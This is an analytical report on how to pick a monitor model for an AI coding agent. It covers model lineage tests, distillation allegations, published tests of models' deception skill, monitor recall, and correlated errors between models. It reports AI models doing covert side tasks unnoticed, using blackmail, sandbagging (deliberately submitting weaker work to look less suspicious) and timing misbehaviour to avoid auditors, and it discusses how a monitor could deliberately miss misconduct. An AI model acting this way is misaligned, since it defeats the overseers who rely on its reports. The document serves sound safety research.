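Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains, any earlier model that the developer modified, and any models on the market that generated training data. A complete and honest summary would therefore reveal some cases where models share weights or training text, or where one was trained on another's outputs. But the summaries are mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so they describe sources broadly and do not show how much each source influenced the model's behaviour. Developers also write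 the summaries themselves, and a company that had secretly trained on a competitor's outputs would be unlikely to list the competitor.

### Comparing weights

A model's weights provide evidence of its lineage that does not depend on the developer's account of its training. Zhu and colleagues devised tests that use the order of hidden units, small components that respond to patterns in the input. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of these units, and shuffling them along with their connections would not change the model's answers. Their order comes from the random initial weights, and ordinary training preserves it. Two models with a common ancestor therefore have similar units in the same positions, whereas two models that were randomly initialized separately do not.

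The basic test takes the same layer from both models and pairs each unit in one with a unit in the other, so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall. It then checks whether the paired units are in the same position. If unit i pairs with unit π(i), and the layer has h units, the agreement is

r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

This is Spearman's rank correlation, r. It equals one when every unit pairs with the unit in its own position and is close to zero when the pairing is random. The models in the main experiment have about 11,000 units per layer, so for unrelated models r would be within 0.02 of zero more than 95% of the time. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would agree at least this well, and combines the p-values from all 32 layers into one.

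Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. In the main examples, the p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent. One related model, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments) after it split from Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself had trained on.

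The user of the test can choose its false alarm rate. With a threshold of one in a million, the test would wrongly link one in a million unrelated pairs on average, provided that training treated all the hidden units alike. The miss rate is less certain. The test missed none of 69 related pairs, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4%. That bound is too low, because a dozen descendants of Llama 2 account for many of the pairs.

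The basic test would miss the relationship if a developer shuffled the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a more robust one. Each hidden unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle must move both together to leave the model's answers unchanged. The robust test pairs the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. It also recognised every related pair, and it still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 layers from scratch. It works on models of different sizes, and showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they behaved as valid p-values should on the 141 unrelated pairs.

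Both tests need the weights of both models, so the owner of a closed model would have to hand over its weights or show them to an auditor both companies trust. The tests also cover less than a developer needs to know when choosing a monitor, because Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one was distilled from the other. To check for false alarms, they trained two models of the same design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests found no relation, as intended, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.93, but a fault in that dataset would have reached both models. A positive result is strong evidence that a monitor and an agent are related, but a negative result rules out only shared starting weights.

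### Comparing outputs

Developers of the leading closed models sell access but keep the weights, so outsiders can compare only the outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses these outputs to build a family tree of models, like those biologists build for species, and also uses it to predict how well models will do on standard tests. To build such a tree, researchers generally give every model the same prompts and measure how much their continuations differ. An algorithm then joins the closest models on a branch, treats them as a group, and repeats the step until every model is in the tree.

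Anyone who can query two models can compare their outputs, but similar outputs can have several causes. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to each possible next token and could not reliably separate related pairs from unrelated ones. CodeLlama is a descendant of Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than did those of two models that had started from separate random weights. One of those two, Meta's original Llama, was closer to Llama 2 in its outputs than any of the four descendants in the comparison.

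Shared data and methods at Meta may explain that closeness, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this. If so, the comparison of outputs detected a real relation that the weight tests are designed to ignore, which could be an advantage when choosing a monitor. But the comparison does not identify the kind of relation, and a tree-building algorithm puts every model on a branch whether or not it has relatives. Before relying on the method, a developer would have to measure its error rate on models of known ancestry.

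### Training on a competitor's outputs

The company that owns a teacher model can sometimes detect distillation in its own account records. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly training on Claude's outputs. They had allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. But some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, which would make Claude a grader in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning as well as a teacher.

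Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other American developers reported similar activity that month. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was distilling its models. Google documented similar attempts on its Gemini models, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

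The alleged scale grew during the year. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts that in June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which had allegedly used Claude's written reasoning to fine-tune versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reported that another of the seven, SenseTime, had allegedly bought Claude transcripts from data vendors. A company that buys data this way may not know which model wrote it.

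The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the advisory named six Chinese companies and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among their targets. A single student model may therefore have teachers from several companies.

The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the accusation against it in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*,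 said that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese state, added that the advisory contained no evidence. In July, Beijing had accused American developers of using Chinese examples to train their models.

Anthropic's claims call for caution because it competes with these companies and presented its February findings as support for its long-held position that chip exports to China should be limited. Outsiders cannot inspect its account records, which are better evidence that somebody collected Claude's outputs than that a particular model learned from them. The records also do not show how much of that model's behaviour came from Claude. The weight tests would not settle these questions, because they classify a model trained on another model's outputs as independent of it.

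Even so, the ministry's defence that models commonly learn from one another does little to reassure a developer who wants an unrelated monitor. If Anthropic is right, a recent Qwen model used to check Claude's code would itself have been trained on Claude's outputs. Adding a second monitor from Moonshot would give less protection than a developer might expect from two separate suppliers, because both monitors would have learned from Claude.

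### What an outsider can learn from behaviour

A developer can test a competitor's model without knowing how the competitor trained it. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI relaxed some of the safety filters around its models, but Anthropic had only the access that ordinary developers have and could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning.

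An auditor built on Claude did much of the work by playing users and inventing their situations. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the results, in most cases with the tested model's identity hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected, while o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of the tests. In separate hand-built scenarios, which the researchers had to modify for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

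An outsider can thus find serious faults in a model with little more than ordinary access, but cannot as easily rule out others. Anthropic built the scenarios by hand around Claude's known problems, so they may have missed faults peculiar to OpenAI's models. Its software also suited Claude better, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of the auditor's conversations. Bowman and colleagues advise treating the scenarios as proof that models will sometimes do such things, not as a measure of how misaligned each one is. They also took some reassurance from the models' time in public use, applying the argument from the deployment record to a competitor's product. The tests used the models as assistants and agents, so they provide little evidence of how reliably any of them would report another model's misconduct.

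The exercise revealed resemblances between the two companies' models. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user. In very long conversations, models from both companies sometimes drifted into effusive gratitude and quasi-spiritual language, though OpenAI's did so less often. Shared web text or similar training methods might explain these resemblances, but the behaviour alone does not show which.

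Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises like this to remain a small part of their work because arranging them takes a lot of effort. They see more promise in publishing test materials for anyone to use. That would improve testing across the industry, but it would also give models more in common, since developers who rely on the same tests will tend to correct the same faults and overlook those the tests don't catch.

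### How the three candidates are related to the agent

The table applies the five kinds of relation to the three candidate monitors for the new coding agent.

| What the monitor may share with the agent | Developer's own older model | Small new model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Possible, if the agent started from this model | Possible, if the developer cut it down from the agent | Unlikely, unless both companies built on the same open model |
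| Public text | Large overlap | Large overlap | Overlap of unknown size |
| Distillation | Possible, with the older model as teacher | Yes, with the agent as teacher | Possible in either direction, or from a common teacher |
| Graders and data vendors | Probably several | Probably most | Perhaps some vendors |
| Methods | Most | Nearly all | Those that are public |

The small new model is almost certainly the agent's closest relative, because it learned directly from the agent's outputs. The older model is probably more distant, unless the agent started from the older model's weights. The developer can determine both relationships from its training records.

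The developer has no such records for the rival's model. It could ask the rival to name, in the contract, any base models, teacher models, graders and data vendors it used to build the monitor. An auditor could compare the two models' weights, and the developer could compare their outputs itself. If the rival refuses to disclose anything, the developer knows only that a different company sells the model. The earlier example's 0.1% probability that models from separate developers share a cause of deception might then be too low.

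## Tests of whether older or smaller models could deceive

A developer who cannot find out what a monitor shares with the agent it watches can still ask whether the monitor could deceive anyone. A clean record gets much of its value from the incapacity argument, which is that a weak model could not keep up a deception for long. Anthropic has published test results relevant to this argument for several generations of Claude.

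### The argument in steps

In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic divides the ability to deceive into three parts. A deceptive model has to think about its plan without writing the thoughts down in readable form, which Anthropic calls opaque reasoning. It has to keep the plan secret, never mentioning it in its answers or written reasoning. It also has to act carefully, carrying out the plan only when it can succeed unnoticed.

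To deceive consistently, a model needs all of these abilities on nearly every occasion, since a single exposed plan could alert the developer's staff. If tests show that a model lacks one of them, and people have watched it on many occasions without seeing any sign of a plan, then it probably has no plan. The tests alone show only that the model is a poor deceiver, so the conclusion also depends on people having actually watched it.

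The argument works best against what Anthropic calls coherent misalignment, where bad aims influence most of what a model does, because such a model would have to hide its aims almost all the time. It is weaker against context-dependent misalignment, where only certain inputs, such as a hidden trigger, bring out the bad behaviour.

### Reasoning without writing

A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so to follow a long chain of steps it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Researchers can therefore measure hidden reasoning by making a model answer immediately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, without written reasoning, could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person around 3.3 minutes. The prompt repeated each problem five times. With the problem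 stated once, the figure was 2.4 minutes.

Another test checks for a private code in a model's written reasoning. Researchers replace the reasoning with a paraphrase, which would destroy any such code, and check whether the model still reaches the answer. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did as well at mathematics with the paraphrase as with their own words. Anthropic concludes from this only that a model that never writes about a subject is probably not thinking about it in many steps. Anthropic also notes that models often leave important considerations out of their reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning does not prove good intentions.

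This limit restricts an agent much more than a monitor. An agent that wanted to sabotage a research project would need a long plan and would have to work it out again in each new session. A monitor that wanted to help would only have to recognise misconduct and approve it, a decision that a person could probably make in well under three minutes. Anthropic concedes that some tasks, such as subtle sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), may not need much step-by-step reasoning, and a monitor that deliberately misses misconduct is sandbagging.

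### Doing one task while hiding another

Anthropic's main test of secret keeping is SHADE-Arena, a collection of simulated workplaces. Researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tell it to do both without arousing suspicion. In the 2025 version, a monitor running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 rated how suspicious each run looked, from 0 to 100. The model succeeded if it completed the side task and its rating stayed below 30, a threshold that kept false alarms under 1%. Because the researchers instruct the model to deceive, the test measures its skill at deception, not its inclination to deceive.

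The table shows the share of runs in which each model completed the side task unnoticed. The figures for the first two models come from Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, and those for Opus 4.6 come from its February 2026 report.

| Model | Written reasoning on and monitored | No written reasoning | Hidden scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 17% | 26% |
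| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 16% | Not reported |

Opus 4 scored 26% on the side tasks with a hidden scratchpad, which shows it had some skill at them, but it could not avoid mentioning them in its monitored reasoning. Claude models of that period often wrote in that reasoning that it was important not to mention the side task.

Opus 4.6 had less of this weakness. Anthropic wrote in February that a model with a real hidden goal and an 18% success rate would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That may be right, but the success rate does not establish it, because it does not measure how often monitors catch attempts. A run also counts as a failure if the model fails at the side task and nobody notices, which would leave a clean record. Anthropic itself says that the test does not provide strong evidence, partly because nobody knows how well a person would do.

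Two months later, Mythos Preview completed side tasks unnoticed in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Because this figure leaves out runs with short reasoning, it does not mean that Mythos Preview was worse at this than Opus 4.6. If the two tests were otherwise alike, most of Opus 4.6's successes probably came in runs with short reasoning.

Anthropic's later publications differ slightly in how they rate the risk from misalignment. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, concludes that the model's observed covert abilities do not reduce the company's confidence in its risk assessment, and rates the overall risk from misalignment as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a new risk report in August that raised its estimate of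 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. That rating covers much more than the ability to deceive, but Anthropic's earlier reports had discounted this danger partly because the models were poor deceivers.

### Choosing the moment

A deceptive monitor would have to behave well whenever its developer was testing it. In 2025 Anthropic ran a simple test of this ability. The model made a long series of decisions without written reasoning, and had to misbehave at least once but never when an auditor was checking. When nothing indicated which decisions the auditor would check, Opus 4 failed in every run of 500 or more decisions. When the checked decisions came with recognisable test questions, Opus 4 succeeded in 75.3% of runs of 5,000 decisions, compared with 6.3% for Sonnet 3.7.

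Of the published results, this one comes closest to what a deceptive monitor would need to do, and it is the least reassuring. The test questions were easy to recognise, and Anthropic had told the model how the auditing worked. Anthropic still called the improvement concerning because it came within one generation and without any written reasoning that a person could have read.

Tests of the same skill in 2026 gave weaker or more mixed results. The February report gives no usable figure for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic thought its tests had failed to bring out the model's full ability. In April, researchers told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only when it was confident of going unnoticed. It attempted only one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded at that task about 35% of the time, but the same instruction lowered its success rate in a second set of simulations. No Claude model in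 the April tests could perform an action at a chosen low rate under realistic conditions.

### Whether a model could fake weakness

A model might do badly on these tests because it is hiding its ability. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely for Mythos Preview, as it did for Opus 4, partly because scores on the side-task tests have again followed a plausible trend. But Anthropic found one transcript, from a different test, in which Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. In April, Anthropic said it was moderately confident that sandbagging had not spoiled its tests, but less confident than it had been about earlier models.

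Even if a model is not underperforming on purpose, a low score can also mislead if the researchers have not brought out the model's best performance. They improved the instructions by trial and error but mostly did not train the models on the tests. The tests may also be harder than real deception, because the secret is in the prompt, and a model is more likely to repeat a secret from its prompt than to reveal a hidden aim it acquired in training.

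Training can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that the training of Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 had probably discouraged them from putting harmful content in their reasoning. It then changed its practice, but a technical error exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward system in 8% of training episodes. If a model learns to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, reasoning that doesn't mention a plan is weaker evidence that the model has none.

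### Older models and smaller models

Small models support the incapacity argument because they usually have less skill, and old models support it because they have had more scrutiny. By 2025, Anthropic's staff and outside researchers had spent several person-years looking for misaligned aims in Sonnet 3.7. But training methods improve quickly, so a small new model can be more capable than a large old one. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new monitor is weak just because it is cheap to run.

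For the purposes of this argument, a newer small model can be harder to clear than older large ones. The pilot report's conclusions covered Claude Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1, both from Anthropic's line of large models, but not the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, from its line of small models, because Haiku 4.5 was more likely to notice that it was in a test. Release dates are also a poor guide to ability. Claude Opus 5, for example, came out after Claude Fable 5 but is not more capable overall.

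A model's skill at deception does not closely follow its age or general ability. With its reasoning monitored, Sonnet 3.7 did better at the covert side tasks than the newer and more capable Opus 4. Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview at acting at a chosen low rate and at keeping a password secret through long conversations, although no recent Claude model could keep the password secret reliably. A developer therefore has to test the model that will serve as the monitor, because it may be better at deception than a larger or newer relative.

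An old model has one advantage over a small new one because its training data ended before its successors existed and before anyone described how their developer oversees them. Opus 5 has knowledge up to May 2026, so its training data could include the April report on how Anthropic monitors its models. Anthropic removed the details of known weaknesses from the public version of that report, partly to keep them out of future training data.

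Published research can change how a model behaves. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the character of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own experiments, probably because the published transcripts had entered the training data. Anthropic says it largely removed this behaviour before release. A model that finished training before the experiment could not have learned this behaviour from the transcripts.

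A monitor's ignorance gives limited protection against deception by the monitor, because it reads about the agent's work and may find a description of the oversight system in a file the agent has opened. It will also be unfamiliar with newer tools and programming libraries, which probably makes it more likely to miss problems unintentionally.

### Misalignment in small models

A weak model can still have bad aims or habits, as the lower honesty scores of small open models suggest.

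Emergent misalignment occurs when a model that was rewarded in training for a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Anthropic deliberately produced this in four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, using realistic variants of its normal training. An automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models, and a brief human review found highly concerning deceptive behaviour in each. The reviewers also found some concerning behaviour in the comparison models, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them.

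In an earlier exercise, researchers trained Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, to be subtly misaligned and worked hard to hide the fault. Human investigators still found it and traced its cause. The exercise shows that a small model can have a hidden fault and that careful people can find it.

These cases differ from planned deception because the models did not devise their own strategy. The Haiku model's concealment came from its trainers. Emergent misalignment can spread as a habit, without the model judging when it is safe to misbehave, so it often appears openly. Similarly, the worst behaviour Anthropic could draw out of Opus 4 was often cartoonish and showed little competence, as if the model could not act out of character and think strategically at the same time.

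A small monitor with a habit of this kind might approve harmful commands for no strategic reason. Planted commands would probably expose the habit, because the monitor would not be trying to tell tests from real work. They would be less effective against a fault that appears only in rare conditions. The audit in Anthropic's most recent exercise missed such a fault in a model, although the company's monitoring flagged the harmful behaviour itself.

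The February 2026 report lists the alignment of some small models, which Anthropic uses to classify requests and block misuse, as "Not evaluated". Anthropic says many of its models have such limited abilities or uses that it considers the risk low more or less regardless of their alignment. That is reasonable for planned deception, but it leaves bad habits and hidden triggers to be found by tests of how well the classifiers do their job, and those tests would find a trigger only by luck.

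### The cost of weakness

A developer who picks a weak monitor to avoid deliberate misses accepts that it will miss more attacks by mistake. In 2025, Anthropic's monitor running on Sonnet 3.7 had a recall of 50% on synthetic attacks and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% on the company's own traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a recall of 91% for a monitor running on Opus 4.5, based on 187 synthetic attacks. On simple attacks from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the older monitor caught 70%, and the newer one caught all 37 it was tested on.

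With a sample of 187, the newer monitor's recall on such attacks is between roughly 86% and 94%, so chance does not explain the difference. But Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the newer monitor, and any monitor catches more if it flags more. The Opus 4.5 monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, which a second model then filtered. In 2025 the threshold was strict enough to send researchers only about ten actions a week. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from a looser threshold. The pilot report also gives some reason to doubt that a stronger model makes a better monitor, because monitors running on the same model as the agent caught synthetic attacks only about as well as a weaker model did.

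In the April 2026 report, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 as a monitor both with and without written reasoning of its own. Reasoning raised recall on synthetic dangerous transcripts from 92% to 100%, but lowered it slightly on a harder set, from 90% to 87%. The monitor also flagged more ordinary traffic with reasoning (1%) than without it (0.3%), although the two figures come from different periods. Although Opus 4.6 is a strong model, it missed most of the misconduct in the harder set when researchers placed it between two very long stretches of harmless work. Recall fell to 5% without reasoning and 32% with it.

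Whether high recall is worth a greater risk of deception depends on how often the agent misbehaves. Let d be the chance that the monitor is deceptive and m the share of misconduct that it misses honestly. If a deceptive monitor reports nothing, and honest misses are independent of each other, the chance that n attempts all go unreported is

d + (1 − d)mⁿ

The table compares two monitors. The weak one has 50% recall and a 0.05% chance of being deceptive, and the strong one has 91% recall and a 5% chance. The recall figures are Anthropic's, and the chances of deception come from the earlier illustration.

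| Attempts by the agent | Weak monitor reports none | Strong monitor reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 13% | 5% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 5% |

With these inputs, the strong monitor is better if a single act could do irreparable damage, even though it is a hundred times more likely to be deceptive. If the agent would have to misbehave many times to do serious harm, the weak monitor is better because it will probably catch at least one attempt. This assumes that the weak monitor's misses are independent. If the agent keeps repeating a kind of misconduct that the monitor cannot recognise, repeated attempts don't improve its chance of catching the agent.

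### Checking a strong monitor on its one task

A developer might reply that a strong monitor need not be trustworthy in general, because it only reads transcripts and reports on them. It needs no tools and no memory between transcripts, and the developer can test it on that task thousands of times. If it reliably reports misconduct in transcripts, its behaviour elsewhere hardly matters.

The reply is sound for unintentional misses, and Anthropic has some evidence of this kind on deliberate ones. For its 2026 reports, staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had graded or monitored in key settings. They selected a substantial minority of these transcripts without using the models' scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a model had tampered with its scores. Anthropic also read some of its monitors' reasoning traces and believes that the monitors report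 what they notice.

Researchers have also tested whether a monitor would overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, as a misaligned monitor might. Anthropic has repeated such tests since 2025 without seeing any concerning behaviour. It warns that the samples were small and the scenarios probably unrealistic, and in 2025 it described some of the staged misconduct as cartoonish. Most of its confidence that Opus 4 would not deliberately stay silent came from other evidence about the model's goals rather than from these tests.

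Thousands of tests add little if the monitor can tell them from real work, and Opus 4 could already make such a distinction when the signs were obvious. The best test cases are real transcripts or lightly edited versions of them, but these are scarce. The Opus 4.5 monitor caught all five edited transcripts that Anthropic tried, but a monitor that misses 45% of such cases would still catch all five one time in twenty. The Opus 4.6 monitor, using written reasoning, flagged five of seven real transcripts in which an agent had behaved recklessly or created a security risk.

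A developer could also run a strong model as a monitor without letting it write any reasoning. That would limit how elaborate a hidden plan could be, but it would lower recall somewhat on most of Anthropic's test sets. It would also remove text that might show the monitor had detected misconduct and deliberately not reported it.

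## Experiments on shared errors between language models

The best-known experiment on shared failures used human programmers, and researchers have since repeated it with AI. They have also compared the errors of hundreds of language models on exam questions, which gives a rough idea of how much two monitors' misses might overlap.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would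 not remove a fault common to many programs. The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its successors. The observed number is about a hundred standard deviations higher.

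The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher or campus does not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, the explanation that Eckhardt and Lee expressed mathematically.

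The result angered some supporters of building systems from several versions of a program. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students attributed it to casual student programming, too little testing and a task too small to allow much diversity. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which they had found only two pairs of identical faults. Nearly five years after first publishing the result, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults does not measure joint failures. They added that the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

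A NASA-led repeat of the experiment was stronger evidence than either side's arguments. It used 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported the results, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was a co-author.

Majority voting still reduced failures in the original experiment. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one in a million.

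### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for three programs, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

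Switching to another company's agent often did not change which inputs caused failures. Among 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Much of the overlap came from one geometry error. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents tested the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

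Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed more than 10,000 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, probably because at least two of their members had made the same geometrical error.

A single task might exaggerate the overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from one model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote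 achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language made a small difference and changing the prompt almost none, so running one model twice with different instructions is unlikely to improve reliability much.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The average on Helm was 60%, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the average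 was 42% and random choice would give 13%.

They then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to this agreement with the others held fixed. The table gives the results in percentage points. The last row adds up three of their coefficients for a pair whose models are both one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
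| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, which includes many closed commercial models, accuracy had about six times the effect of a shared developer. On the other leaderboard, which covers only open models, a shared developer had slightly more effect than accuracy, and a shared architecture further increased agreement.

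In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions themselves and compared the models' ratings with their own. The models' deviations from the human ratings were again correlated, and more so for accurate models, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

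Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answers more often than their known history would suggest. A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relation between the two. A developer who chose one of these models to monitor the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

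The same data show how shared errors can mislead a model that checks another's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the grader's own developer.

The 60% figure needs care when applied to monitors, though, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong. If two monitors give yes-or-no verdicts and are both wrong about a command, they have necessarily made the same mistake. For them, how often both are wrong matters, and φ, the correlation between their errors, captures this.

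### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised a measure, κp, that accounts for this. To calculate it, they first multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible answer to a question, then add up the products. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities.

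Next they calculate the agreement to expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and every question has k options, this is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the correct answer, and the second covers agreement by luck on a wrong one. The measure is then

κp = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

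κp is zero for models that agree only as much as their accuracy implies and one for models that always agree. Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80%, κp is about 0.42. For two monitors that give definite yes-or-no verdicts and have the same error rate, κp equals φ.

Goel and colleagues used κp to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine open models judged free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. More accurate models score higher and also tend to resemble a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation then fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending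 on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate.

Earlier work had found that judges favour their own outputs, so some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking. These results suggest that judges also favour any model that makes mistakes similar to their own, whoever built it. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable.

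### Panels of judges

Several 2026 studies express overlap as a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

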